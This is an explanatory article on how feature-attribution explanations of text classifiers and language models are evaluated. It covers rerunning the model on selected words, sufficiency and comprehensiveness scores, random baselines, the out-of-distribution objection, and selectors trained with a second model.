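# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations: recovering the model's prediction and asking crowd workers

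## What a feature attribution is and what it means to score one

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In a text, the parts are words or the word fragments (tokens) that a language model splits its input into. Readers usually see the scores as a heat map, with darker shading on the words that score higher. Over the last decade, researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing these scores, called explainers. Two explainers often give the same words different scores, so researchers have also had to devise tests for telling a good attribution from a bad one. Some tests rerun a model on the words that the explainer ranked highest. Others show those words to people, usually crowd workers paid by the task online, and check whether the people can understand or use them.

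### One short film review

Take the review "Great movie for a great nap!" Most people will read it as a joke at the film's expense. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a paper on a software library for comparing explainers, gave it to a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts texts into positive, neutral and negative. The classifier missed the joke. It put the probability of Positive at 0.92, of Neutral at 0.06 and of Negative at 0.01. (The paper's prose has the labels the wrong way round, but the printed output is clear.) The library then computed how much each token contributed to the Positive label, according to several explainers. Three of them gave these scores:

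| Explainer | Great | movie | for | a | great | nap | ! | Top two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −0.00 | 0.05 | Great, great |
| LIME | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | nap, ! |
| Gradient | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.05 | nap, movie |

A negative score marks a token that pushed the classifier away from Positive. According to the SHAP row, the two "greats" contributed most to the Positive prediction and "nap" had no effect, while according to the LIME row, "nap" contributed most.

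Most tests use a set of selected words, which many papers call the rationale, rather than the scores themselves. Attanasio and colleagues drop the tokens with negative scores, keep the top k per cent, and repeat the test for k from 10 to 100. Other researchers fix the number of words. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation (2022)* reduces each film review to ten words. Thirty university students then guessed the sentiment from lists such as "awful, bad, bad, bad, horrible, grade, turkey, instead, reason, dialog". Selecting words loses information, because a word that scored 0.35 and a word that scored 0.12 look the same once both are on the list. The researcher also decides where the list stops.

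### How explainers arrive at their scores

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. It makes thousands of copies of the text with random words deleted, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting for more. A word's score is its weight in that sum. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no weighted sum that describes the model faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original text.

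SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. A word's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that word is added to the input, averaged over every order in which the words could be added. In a made-up example, a model's output is 0.50 with no words, 0.90 with "great" alone, 0.60 with "movie" alone and 0.92 with both. "Great" adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.32 if it comes second, so its score is 0.36. "Movie" adds 0.10 or 0.02, so its score is 0.06. The two scores sum to 0.42, the difference between 0.50 and 0.92. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that this is the only way to assign additive scores that has this property and two others. One of those two is that a word's score must not fall when a change to the model leaves the word's contribution the same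 or larger. (The SHAP row in the table sums to 0.98, more than the 0.92 there would be to divide, so the library has probably rescaled the scores. Rescaling would not change the order of the words.) Seven tokens have 128 subsets, and a full-length review has far too many to run, so in practice SHAP estimates the average from a sample. It also needs a way to represent a missing word, since most models cannot take a text with gaps in it.

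Gradient methods use the model's internals. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output would change if those numbers changed slightly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews many refinements, including multiplying the gradient by the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from an uninformative baseline to the actual input.

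Attention weights take almost no extra computation to obtain, because current language models already compute them. At each layer, the model builds its representation of a position in the text from a weighted average of vectors, one for each word, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. A large weight does not always mean a large contribution, because the average multiplies each weight by a vector, and a heavily weighted word contributes little if its vector barely moves the output. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, accordingly treat raw attention as one baseline among several. They work with Llama and Mistral, which generate text one token at a time, so each new token needs its own attribution.

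A trained selector is a neural network that learns to choose the words. The best-known one, L2X, comes from *Learning to Explain (2018)*. For each text, the selector picks k words, and a second model, which receives only those words, tries to reproduce the original model's output. *Explaining by Removing (2020)* describes how the two are trained jointly. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks (2018)*, the aim is to maximise I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected words X_S and the output Y, which is roughly how much one can learn about the output from the words. L2X is therefore trained to do nearly the same thing that is measured by testing whether some model can recover the prediction from the selected words. Neither LIME nor SHAP is directly designed to do this.

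### Why there is no answer key

Nobody can look up the correct attribution for "Great movie for a great nap!" Researchers can inspect every step of the classifier's arithmetic, but no step shows how much of the 0.92 is due to "nap". Wang and colleagues describe this as a system with too few equations. Each word has an unknown score, and there is only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Researchers rule some out by imposing conditions that any good attribution ought to meet, such as requiring the scores to sum to the output. Wang and colleagues warn that these conditions may still not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

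Explainers differ in what baseline they compare the input with and how they delete features from it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these choices and concludes that no explainer is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. Some of that disagreement arises because explainers measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the input, while SHAP measures the effect of adding words, and both can be correct. Still, a reader who wants to know why the classifier called the nap joke positive gets "great" from one and "nap" from the other, and the heat-maps alone give no reason to prefer either.

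Looking closely at attributions doesn't show whether they are correct. One negative review in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts (2025)* includes the line "Rating: 4/10". An explainer called HTA gave its highest score to "10", and LIME gave its highest to "vampire". A person would have pointed to the 4. The explainers may be wrong about the model, or the model may really react to odd things and one of the explainers has correctly identified one.

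The exceptions are models that researchers build themselves so that they know which features count. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words on any text, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. An explainer that passes this test on a small classifier may not pass on a large neural network, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that no ground truth exists for models trained on real data.

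### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on natural language processing, distinguishes two properties that many earlier authors had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

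Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a plausible but unfaithful explanation with an imagined system that colours in random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn that sensible-looking heat-maps go with correct answers, and they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the scores are random by design. We can extend their example. If a user sees a glowing review with only the commas coloured in, they can infer that the classifier got it wrong and must have answered "negative". The heat-map would help users predict the model's output even though it misrepresents how every word affected that output.

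An explanation can look absurd and still be true of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent, while a version trained after the researchers had removed many such words by hand reached 69.0 per cent. This evidence does not come from LIME, and it makes it likely that the explanation was substantially true.

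A panel of readers would probably have marked that explanation down. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People who already understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to testing faithfulness against the words that human annotators have marked as evidence for the correct label. An annotator would surely mark "nap" in the nap review, and an explainer that picked "nap" would score well for agreement, but the classifier predicted Positive, and the annotator does not know why. Attanasio and colleagues correctly list the three such measures of agreement in their library under plausibility.

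Testing faithfulness without people requires assumptions about how a model's reasoning affects its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers have relied on three, often without stating them. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so an explainer that gives different explanations for them is unfaithful. The second is that a single model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if it reasons similarly about them. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently, which would justify testing an explanation by deleting the top words and observing the output. Texts that violate this third assumption are easy to find ("not bad" is one), and Jacovi and Goldberg report it without endorsing it. They also expect every explainer to fail on some input, because an explanation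 simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore want researchers to evaluate the degree to which an explainer is faithful for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Three levels of evaluation

An older scheme, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), sorts tests into three levels by who takes part. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting what the model will output. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants and computes a score as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but that validation is still limited. Baer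 and colleagues tested heat-maps over time-series data at four levels of correctness with 200 participants. People predicted a simulated classifier less well at 70 per cent correctness than at 100, but the study could not establish a difference between 85 and 100.

Some scores are computed without participants, either by rerunning the original model on the selected words or by training a second model to recover the prediction from them. Proofs and specially built counterexamples also need no participants, but they test the score itself. An evaluation is human-grounded when crowd workers name the label from a handful of words, predict the model's output or rate an explanation's quality. Audits of crowd work and validation studies fall outside this scheme because they test whether scores from these levels can be trusted. Tests with experts doing their own work are the rarest for text because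 they are the most expensive.

The level of a test does not settle what we can conclude about the model from its result. Ranking the levels with doctors at the top is fair for usefulness, which Doshi-Velez and Kim set out to measure. The ranking fails for faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's random heat-map could do well with doctors too. Tests without people don't necessarily measure faithfulness either. For example, agreement with annotators' highlights is a computed score, but it measures plausibility. If the model repeats its prediction on the words an explainer selects, or crowd workers can name the label from them, does that show that the explanation is right about the model?

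## Rerunning the model on the selected words

The easiest way to test a set of selected words is to feed them back into the model. Suppose a classifier labels a review Positive and an explainer picks out ten of its words. If the classifier still outputs Positive when given only those ten words, they were at least enough to produce that label. This test needs no annotators or second model, only a few more runs of the model under study.

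### Post-hoc accuracy

The simplest score of this kind is post-hoc accuracy, which *Learning to Explain* introduced together with L2X. The researcher runs the model on the full text and notes the label. The explainer then chooses v words, the researcher blanks out the rest, and the model runs again. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of texts on which the two labels agree. For M texts,

post-hoc accuracy(v) = (1/M) × Σ 1[yᵥ = y]

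where y is the model's label for the full text, yᵥ is its label for the v selected words, and 1[ ] counts 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The true label plays no part. If the classifier that took the nap review for praise outputs Positive again on "great, great", the test counts a hit.

The researchers first applied L2X to film reviews from IMDB. The model was a convolutional network, which scans a text a few words at a time, and it classified 90 per cent of the test reviews correctly. L2X selected ten words from each review, about 4 per cent of the average length of 231 words, and the researchers replaced the numbers representing the remaining words with zeros. The network then gave about 91 per cent of the reviews the same label it had given the full text.

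That is a substantial result. IMDB has as many positive reviews as negative ones, so a network that fell back on one label whenever it received fragments would have matched itself only about half the time. But there is nothing to set the 91 per cent against. The paper reports the score on reviews for L2X alone, with no figure for LIME, SHAP or ten words drawn at random. (A comparison would have favoured L2X anyway, given how it is trained.)

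The paper also applied the score to a second network, which reads a review sentence by sentence, and used L2X to select one sentence from each review. The network's label for that sentence matched its label for the full review 84 or 85 per cent of the time (the paper's text and table give slightly different figures). Agreement was lower than for the first network, even though an average sentence in these reviews has about 22 words, more than twice what the first network received. The networks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the idea that ten words picked from anywhere in a review can preserve the model's prediction better than a single sentence.

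In a two-label task, post-hoc accuracy counts a label recovered with a confidence of 0.51 the same as one recovered with 0.99. The score also ignores the words the explainer left out. If a review gives the same verdict in five different ways, several sets of ten words would each recover the label, and the score doesn't show which of them the model relied on when it had the whole review.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

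DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, addressed both problems. ERASER is a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, and it comes with two scores that use the model's confidence instead of its label. Write p( ) for the model's confidence in the label it gave to the full text x, and r for the selected words. Then

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

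comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it receives only the selected words, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when those words are removed, so higher is better.

For example, a two-label classifier might label a review positive with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence in that label is 0.85 on the selected words alone and 0.55 on the rest of the review. Sufficiency is therefore 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The selected words alone still give a positive label, so the review counts as a match for post-hoc accuracy. These are good scores, but the rest of the review also gives a positive label. The explainer has therefore found words that matter and missed others that are enough to produce the same label.

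An explanation can score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the classifier's confidence is 0.95 on the full text, 0.93 on "superb" alone and 0.94 when only "superb" is removed. An explainer that selects "superb" gets an excellent sufficiency of 0.02 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.01. The explainer has made no obvious mistake. Either word is enough to support the prediction, and comprehensiveness tends to be low when another word in the text can replace the selected one.

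Both scores depend on how many words the explainer may keep. DeYoung and colleagues first set this number for each dataset to the average length of the evidence people had marked. They also propose averaging over five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and call the result the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC. The formula divides by six rather than five, apparently because it counts a starting step before any words are removed.

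The same percentage can be a very different number of tokens in different texts. ERASER's film reviews average 774 tokens, so 1 per cent is about eight tokens. Its e-SNLI sentence pairs average 16 tokens, so 1 per cent is about a sixth of a token. The two smallest cut-offs therefore leave the model with at most one token on e-SNLI, and no explainer can do well on them. Other papers use different cut-offs but still call the score AOPC, so a reader can learn little from an AOPC of 0.3 unless the paper lists the cut-offs used.

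Some papers also reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) subtract the loss from 1, so the 0.05 in the example becomes 0.95. They count a negative loss as zero. In ERASER's results for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME has an average sufficiency of −0.154, which means that the model was, on average, more confident on LIME's selections than on the full passages. The original formula scores a negative loss as better than a perfect match, whereas the changed formula scores it the same as a perfect match.

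### When any words will do

Suppose a classifier outputs Positive with a confidence of 0.88 on a blank page and 0.90 on a particular review. If a useless explainer selects "the", "of" and "a" from the review, the classifier returns to Positive at 0.88. The explainer is then credited with recovering the prediction, with a sufficiency of 0.02. If the classifier labels 70 per cent of all texts Positive, an explainer that picks only function words gets a post-hoc accuracy of 70 per cent, because it recovers every positive prediction and no negative ones. This happens without anyone trying to exploit the classifier's default, though an explainer could also do so deliberately.

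Comprehensiveness only partly solves this problem. Removing "the", "of" and "a" leaves the confidence at 0.90, so the useless explainer scores zero, as it should. But if a better explainer selects "superb" and the classifier's confidence falls to 0.88 without it, that explainer scores only 0.02. The classifier may have made its prediction because the review contained nothing negative, and no selection of words from the review can express that.

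Something like this probably happened in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021). The paper presents GMASK, an explainer for models that compare two sentences. GMASK sorts the words of both sentences into groups and learns which groups to keep, so "guitar" in one sentence and "banjo" in the other can be kept or dropped together. One of the models the paper explains is a small attention-based network that is only 68.30 per cent accurate on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. On those pairs, every explainer had an extremely high post-hoc accuracy.

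Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. They argue that it was already wrong on the full pairs, so any random words would make it wrong again. Low accuracy can't fully explain the result, because the network was right on most pairs. Post-hoc accuracy also compares the network's label for the full pair with its label for the selected words, so mistakes don't by themselves produce agreement. A network that gives nearly every input the same label would produce agreement, and 68.30 per cent is a plausible accuracy for such a network if one label is much more common than the other.

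Another score in the same paper also suggests that the network gives a default answer on MRPC. In a degradation test, the researcher deletes words in order of importance, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measures the average gap between the two confidence curves. Chen and colleagues rescale confidence so that the full text scores 1 and the fully erased text scores 0, so a gap above 1 is possible only if a curve goes outside that range. For this network, the gaps on MRPC run from 1.367 to 2.790, while none exceeds 0.620 on the three other datasets. Gaps as large as those on MRPC arise most easily when confidence is almost the same on intact and erased pairs, as it would be with a default answer, because rescaling then magnifies small changes. This is still an inference, and counting how often the network gives each label would settle it.

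As a check, DeYoung and colleagues gave every token a random score, selected the top-scoring tokens as if an explainer had chosen them, and averaged the results of ten such runs. The table shows their results on three datasets. In FEVER, the task is to decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim. In e-SNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

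| Dataset and score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
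| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, all three explainers clearly beat random selection. On FEVER, attention has the same sufficiency as random selection, and the gradient method is slightly worse. On e-SNLI, attention is clearly worse than random. Without the last column for comparison, a reader might think 0.122 is a good score.

LIME scores best in every row. This is partly because its explanations are good, but the test also favors it, since both delete words and record the model's output.

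Chrysostomou and Aletras show that the scores can be badly misleading without a random baseline. Using six datasets and five explainers, they trained BERT, a widely used language model, on one set of reviews and tested it on reviews of the same kind and on two other sets. They expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar text, but in many cases the scores went up. One of the explainers, DeepLift, compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews, 0.21 on sentences from film reviews and 0.23 on IMDB.

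But random selection also rises, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift's lead is 0.04 on all three datasets, so its scores improve only as much as the baseline's. The baseline rises even more on sufficiency, where higher is better. The best of the five explainers, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, goes from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on the film sentences, while random selection goes from 0.23 to 0.41. The explainer's score improves by 0.13, but its lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.04.

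Random selection sometimes scores better than an explainer. With a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random selection has a comprehensiveness of 0.27, against 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. Even with a model trained and tested on grocery reviews, DeepLift does worse than random selection on both scores. The attention-times-gradient explainer beats random selection in every case. Chrysostomou and Aletras advise using an explainer on out-of-domain text only if it scores above random, and they suggest that a larger margin means a more faithful explanation. The advice is sound, but the suggestion assumes that the test measures faithfulness once we subtract chance, and a model's reaction to text with words removed may not measure it.

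A paper that reports these scores should also report the scores for randomly chosen words, using the same number of words per text and averaging over several draws. It should give the model's label and confidence on a blank input and break the scores down by predicted label, which would have revealed the problem with the imaginary classifier above. The random baseline alone would have shown that the function words were no better than chance, but not why, and a good explainer on the same model would have looked almost as bad. The paper should also report the model's accuracy on the task. For the two weakest models in ERASER, most explainers score about the same as random selection, which DeYoung and colleagues link to the models' poor performance.

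### Texts unlike any the model has seen

Researchers usually train a review classifier on whole reviews, but a sufficiency test might keep only ten words of a review and replace the rest with zeros. The classifier hasn't been trained on such inputs, so its output may be poor evidence of how it handles whole reviews. If its confidence drops sharply, the cause may be the loss of important words or just the unfamiliar input. This problem, known as the out-of-distribution objection, applies to every score described so far.

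*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Guide Labs on its own model, separates two requirements that these tests combine. The first is agreement, which means that an attribution should predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input. If it gives "superb" a score of 0.30, removing "superb" should lower the output by about 0.30. The second is validity, which means that the model must have been trained to handle the changed input. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness concern agreement. If validity fails, the change in output reflects how the model extrapolates, and an explanation can predict that change perfectly while misdescribing what the model does with ordinary text.

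The objection is stronger against sufficiency than against comprehensiveness when selections are short. If an explanation selects ten words from a 231-word review, the sufficiency test blanks out 96 per cent of the text, compared with 4 per cent in the comprehensiveness test. Closing up the gaps does not solve the problem, because the ten remaining words still do not read like a review. Sometimes the shortened text reads normally but means something else, as when removing "not" from "not bad" reverses the verdict.

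**Training the model on masked text.** The most direct remedy is to train the model on texts with words removed, so that such inputs are familiar before anyone tests an explanation. Hase and colleagues proposed this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with doing it in fine-tuning, the last stage of training for a particular task, and they extend it to pretraining, where the model first learns language. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring hidden tokens. For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability, so the texts range from intact to completely blank. The model thus learns to treat a blank as meaning roughly "no information here".

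This remedy requires a new training run, which changes the model, so the scores describe the new model rather than the existing one the researcher wanted to explain. The new model might use words differently. Training on texts with missing words rewards a model for using whatever clues remain, including ones the original model ignored when it had the full review. Random masking also only partly matches the test. It hides tokens regardless of their meaning, whereas an explainer might keep the ten most emotional words in a review, a combination that random masking would hardly ever produce.

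Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, reports that the model comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B also has other interpretability features built in, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance. Madsen and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives weaker guarantees than pretraining, but fine-tuning is the version most laboratories could afford.

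**Soft masking.** Zhao and Aletras proposed setting some of the numbers that represent a word to zero at random, instead of deleting them all, in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). The word's score determines how many are set to zero. In the sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80 per cent of its numbers and a word with a score of 0.1 keeps about 10 per cent. The comprehensiveness test reverses these proportions. This method doesn't require a cutoff for the list of selected words, and a word that scored 0.35 no longer counts the same as one that scored 0.12.

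Soft masking weakens the objection but does not remove it, because half-erased words were not in the training data either. It also requires evaluators to choose how to convert scores into probabilities, since LIME and SHAP produce negative numbers and numbers on arbitrary scales. Two explainers that rank the words identically can get different results if one's scores are more spread out than the other's. Because the erasure is random, the test also needs several runs per text.

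**Normalising the scores.** Chrysostomou and Aletras divide the loss of confidence by the loss that a blank input causes. Suppose the classifier from the worked example has a confidence of 0.50 on a blank input, 0.40 below its confidence on the full review. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. Normalised sufficiency, which they define so that higher is better, is 1 − 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.875.

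Now suppose the model already gives a blank input 0.85, the same as the selected words. Normalised sufficiency drops to zero, which is correct because the words did no better than a blank input. But normalised comprehensiveness becomes 0.35 / 0.05 = 7, although it is meant to have a maximum of 1. If the blank input gets 0.90, the formula divides by zero. The method works as long as no other input lowers the model's confidence more than a blank one does, and it fails for a model that defaults to the label in question.

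Edin and colleagues' *Normalized AOPC* (2024) deals with comparisons between models. If a classifier gives a review 0.70 and a blank page 0.50, its confidence has much less room to fall than that of a classifier that starts at 0.99. A comprehensiveness of 0.19 could be close to the best possible for the first and mediocre for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore place each score on a scale from the lowest to the highest that any ordering of the words could get from the same model on the same text. Even the seven tokens of the nap review have 5,040 orderings, so finding these limits for a full review requires an approximate search. Normalising doesn't answer the out-of-distribution objection, because the limits also come from running the model on damaged texts. It also doesn't change the ranking of explainers on any single text.

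Of these remedies, only training on masked text is meant to make the test inputs valid. Another option is to train a new model on the reduced texts, but that tests whether some model can use the selected words and no longer tests the original model.

### When the output is a text

It is easy to check whether two of a classifier's predictions are the same, because each is a label. Comparing a chatbot's replies is harder because they can be paragraphs long. Its reply to half of a prompt will almost never match the original word for word, and even rerunning the whole prompt might not reproduce it, because language models usually pick their words at random from a range of likely ones. Huang and Chan explain one token at a time, which gives them something like a label to compare. But to find out where a claim in a reply came from, a user has to compare whole sentences, and someone must decide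 when two sentences count as the same.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, test three definitions side by side. They turned tables of biographical facts into lists of one-fact sentences and had language models write a biography from each list. An explainer then selects the prompt sentences that contributed to one target sentence in the biography. The researchers prompt the model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others. Sufficiency measures how well the first output preserves the target sentence, and comprehensiveness measures how well the second does. Unlike in ERASER, high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better. The faithfulness gap is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness, and larger is better.

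Their preferred definition of survival is entailment. A separate classifier judges whether the new biography implies the target sentence or contradicts it. The second definition looks for the sentence in the new biography that is closest in meaning to the target and measures how similar they are. The third generates no new text. It measures how probable the model finds the original target sentence after the reduced prompt, on a scale where an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt gives 1. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta:

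| Explainer | Entailment | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI, the explainer that the paper proposes | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to whole sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between prompt and reply | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own ratings of the prompt sentences | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The ranking of the methods depends on how we define whether the target sentence survives. ESCI, the explainer from Rezaee and colleagues, beats simple word matching by entailment but does much worse than it by the other two definitions. Llama's own ratings look slightly useful by entailment but worse than useless by the other two, because the target sentence survives better on the prompt sentences Llama rated as unimportant. Rezaee and colleagues say word matching does well because it preserves surface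 overlap, and they treat entailment as the standard. That seems reasonable for a user who wants to know where a fact came from, but ESCI's advantage over word matching depends on that choice.

The probability score raises a problem we already met with LIME. Some explainers find important sentences by removing them and measuring the drop in the target's probability, so a test based on the same drop favours them. Rezaee and colleagues call this circular, and they use only entailment when they compare ESCI with explainers that can access the model's internals.

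Entailment also has weaknesses as a measure. A new biography that leaves out someone's birthplace neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about it. The classifier has a "neutral" label for such cases, but Rezaee and colleagues remove it to force a decision, and a text that neither implies nor contradicts the sentence then scores 0.5. ESCI's sufficiency under this definition is 0.620 and its comprehensiveness is 0.512. The comprehensiveness score could equally come from biographies that say nothing on the subject, so it doesn't show that half of the target's content survived. A language model may also have learned about the person in training and restore the fact after the sentence that supplied it is removed, which makes a correct explanation look unnecessary.

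The random baseline is less helpful here than it was for classifiers. It selects only a few sentences, so the prompt without them keeps most of the facts, and we would expect a negative gap. Most of the other explainers keep every sentence with a positive score, however many there are. An explainer that keeps nearly the whole prompt gets high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness almost automatically. To tell whether an explainer chose good sentences or just kept many, we would need to compare it with a random selection of the same size.

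The reported numbers may also be unreliable. Rezaee and colleagues repeat the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B. For four explainers (ESCI, LIME, word matching and one that prompts Google's Gemini to rate the sentences), every entailment score for sufficiency is exactly 0.180 higher than with Llama, and every score for comprehensiveness is exactly 0.060 higher. Separate measurements on two models would be very unlikely to differ by such constant amounts.

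Running the model again on the full prompt, which was unnecessary for classifiers, is important here because it would show how often the target sentence survives when nothing has been removed. If it survives only 70 per cent of the time, an explainer with a sufficiency of 0.65 has selected words that preserve the sentence almost as often as the full prompt does. Of the three definitions, only the one based on probability includes the full prompt in its scale.

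## Training a second model to recover the prediction

A film review cut down to ten words is an unusual input for a classifier trained on whole reviews. Several tests therefore pass the selected words to a second model, trained on thousands of these shortened texts to predict the original model's output for the full text. The explanation's fidelity is the share of texts for which the second model's prediction matches that output.

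Training a second model largely answers the out-of-distribution objection, because that model has trained on text with words missing. But the score then depends on both models. A low score may mean that the selected words carry little information or that the second model is too weak to use them. The original model may also have relied on something other than what the second model uses, so a high score means only that something in the selection predicts the label.

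### Selectors that train with a second model

L2X, the selector from *Learning to Explain*, is trained to select the k words X_S that maximise I(X_S; Y), their mutual information with the original model's label Y. Calculating this requires P(Y | X_S), which is how often the original model gives each label to full reviews that share those selected words. If the selector picks "superb" and "moving" from a thousand reviews and the model labels 950 of them positive, the probability of Positive is 0.95. The model's confidence could be very different when it is given only "superb" and "moving", with every other word blanked out. Post-hoc accuracy uses that confidence in place of the true proportion.

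Most sets of ten words turn up in only one review, so nobody can count these proportions. The researchers instead train a network, Q, to estimate them, and the objective becomes

maximise E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

where E is the average over reviews. In words, training adjusts the selector and Q together so that Q gives the original model's label as high a probability as possible. Q can never score better on average than the true proportions would, so (apart from a constant) the new objective is a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose the original model labels 90 per cent of the reviews with certain selected words positive. A network that gives Positive a probability of 0.90 scores −0.33 on average, and one that gives it 0.60 scores −0.55. The words are equally informative in both cases, but the worse network makes them look less so.

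A 231-word review has almost 10¹⁷ possible sets of ten words, too many to try. During training, L2X therefore multiplies the numbers representing each word by a random weight between 0 and 1, which lets the selector improve in small steps. After training, it keeps the k words with the highest scores.

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, add a penalty to this objective. Their selector, VIBI, is meant to

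maximise I(T; Y) − β I(X; T)

where T is the selected words, X is the full review and β is the weight of the penalty. The selection should reveal as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the review. With β at zero, VIBI is L2X. Bang and colleagues want the penalty to discourage redundant words. In a review that keeps repeating "great", they would rather have "great, thought provoking" than "great, great".

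It is doubtful that the penalty does this. I(X; T) is also too hard to calculate, so VIBI actually trains on

maximise E[log Q(Y | T)] − β E[KL(p(Z | X) ‖ r(Z))]

Z records which positions in the review the selector picks, r is the same fixed distribution for every review, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The penalty grows as the selector's probabilities depart from r. It doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it can't directly distinguish the two selections. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, point out a related gap in their own objective, which has the same form. If a selector keeps every sentence of every text, its pattern of selections reveals nothing about the text, but it hasn't shortened anything. They address this by fixing r at a low rate, such as one sentence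 in ten.

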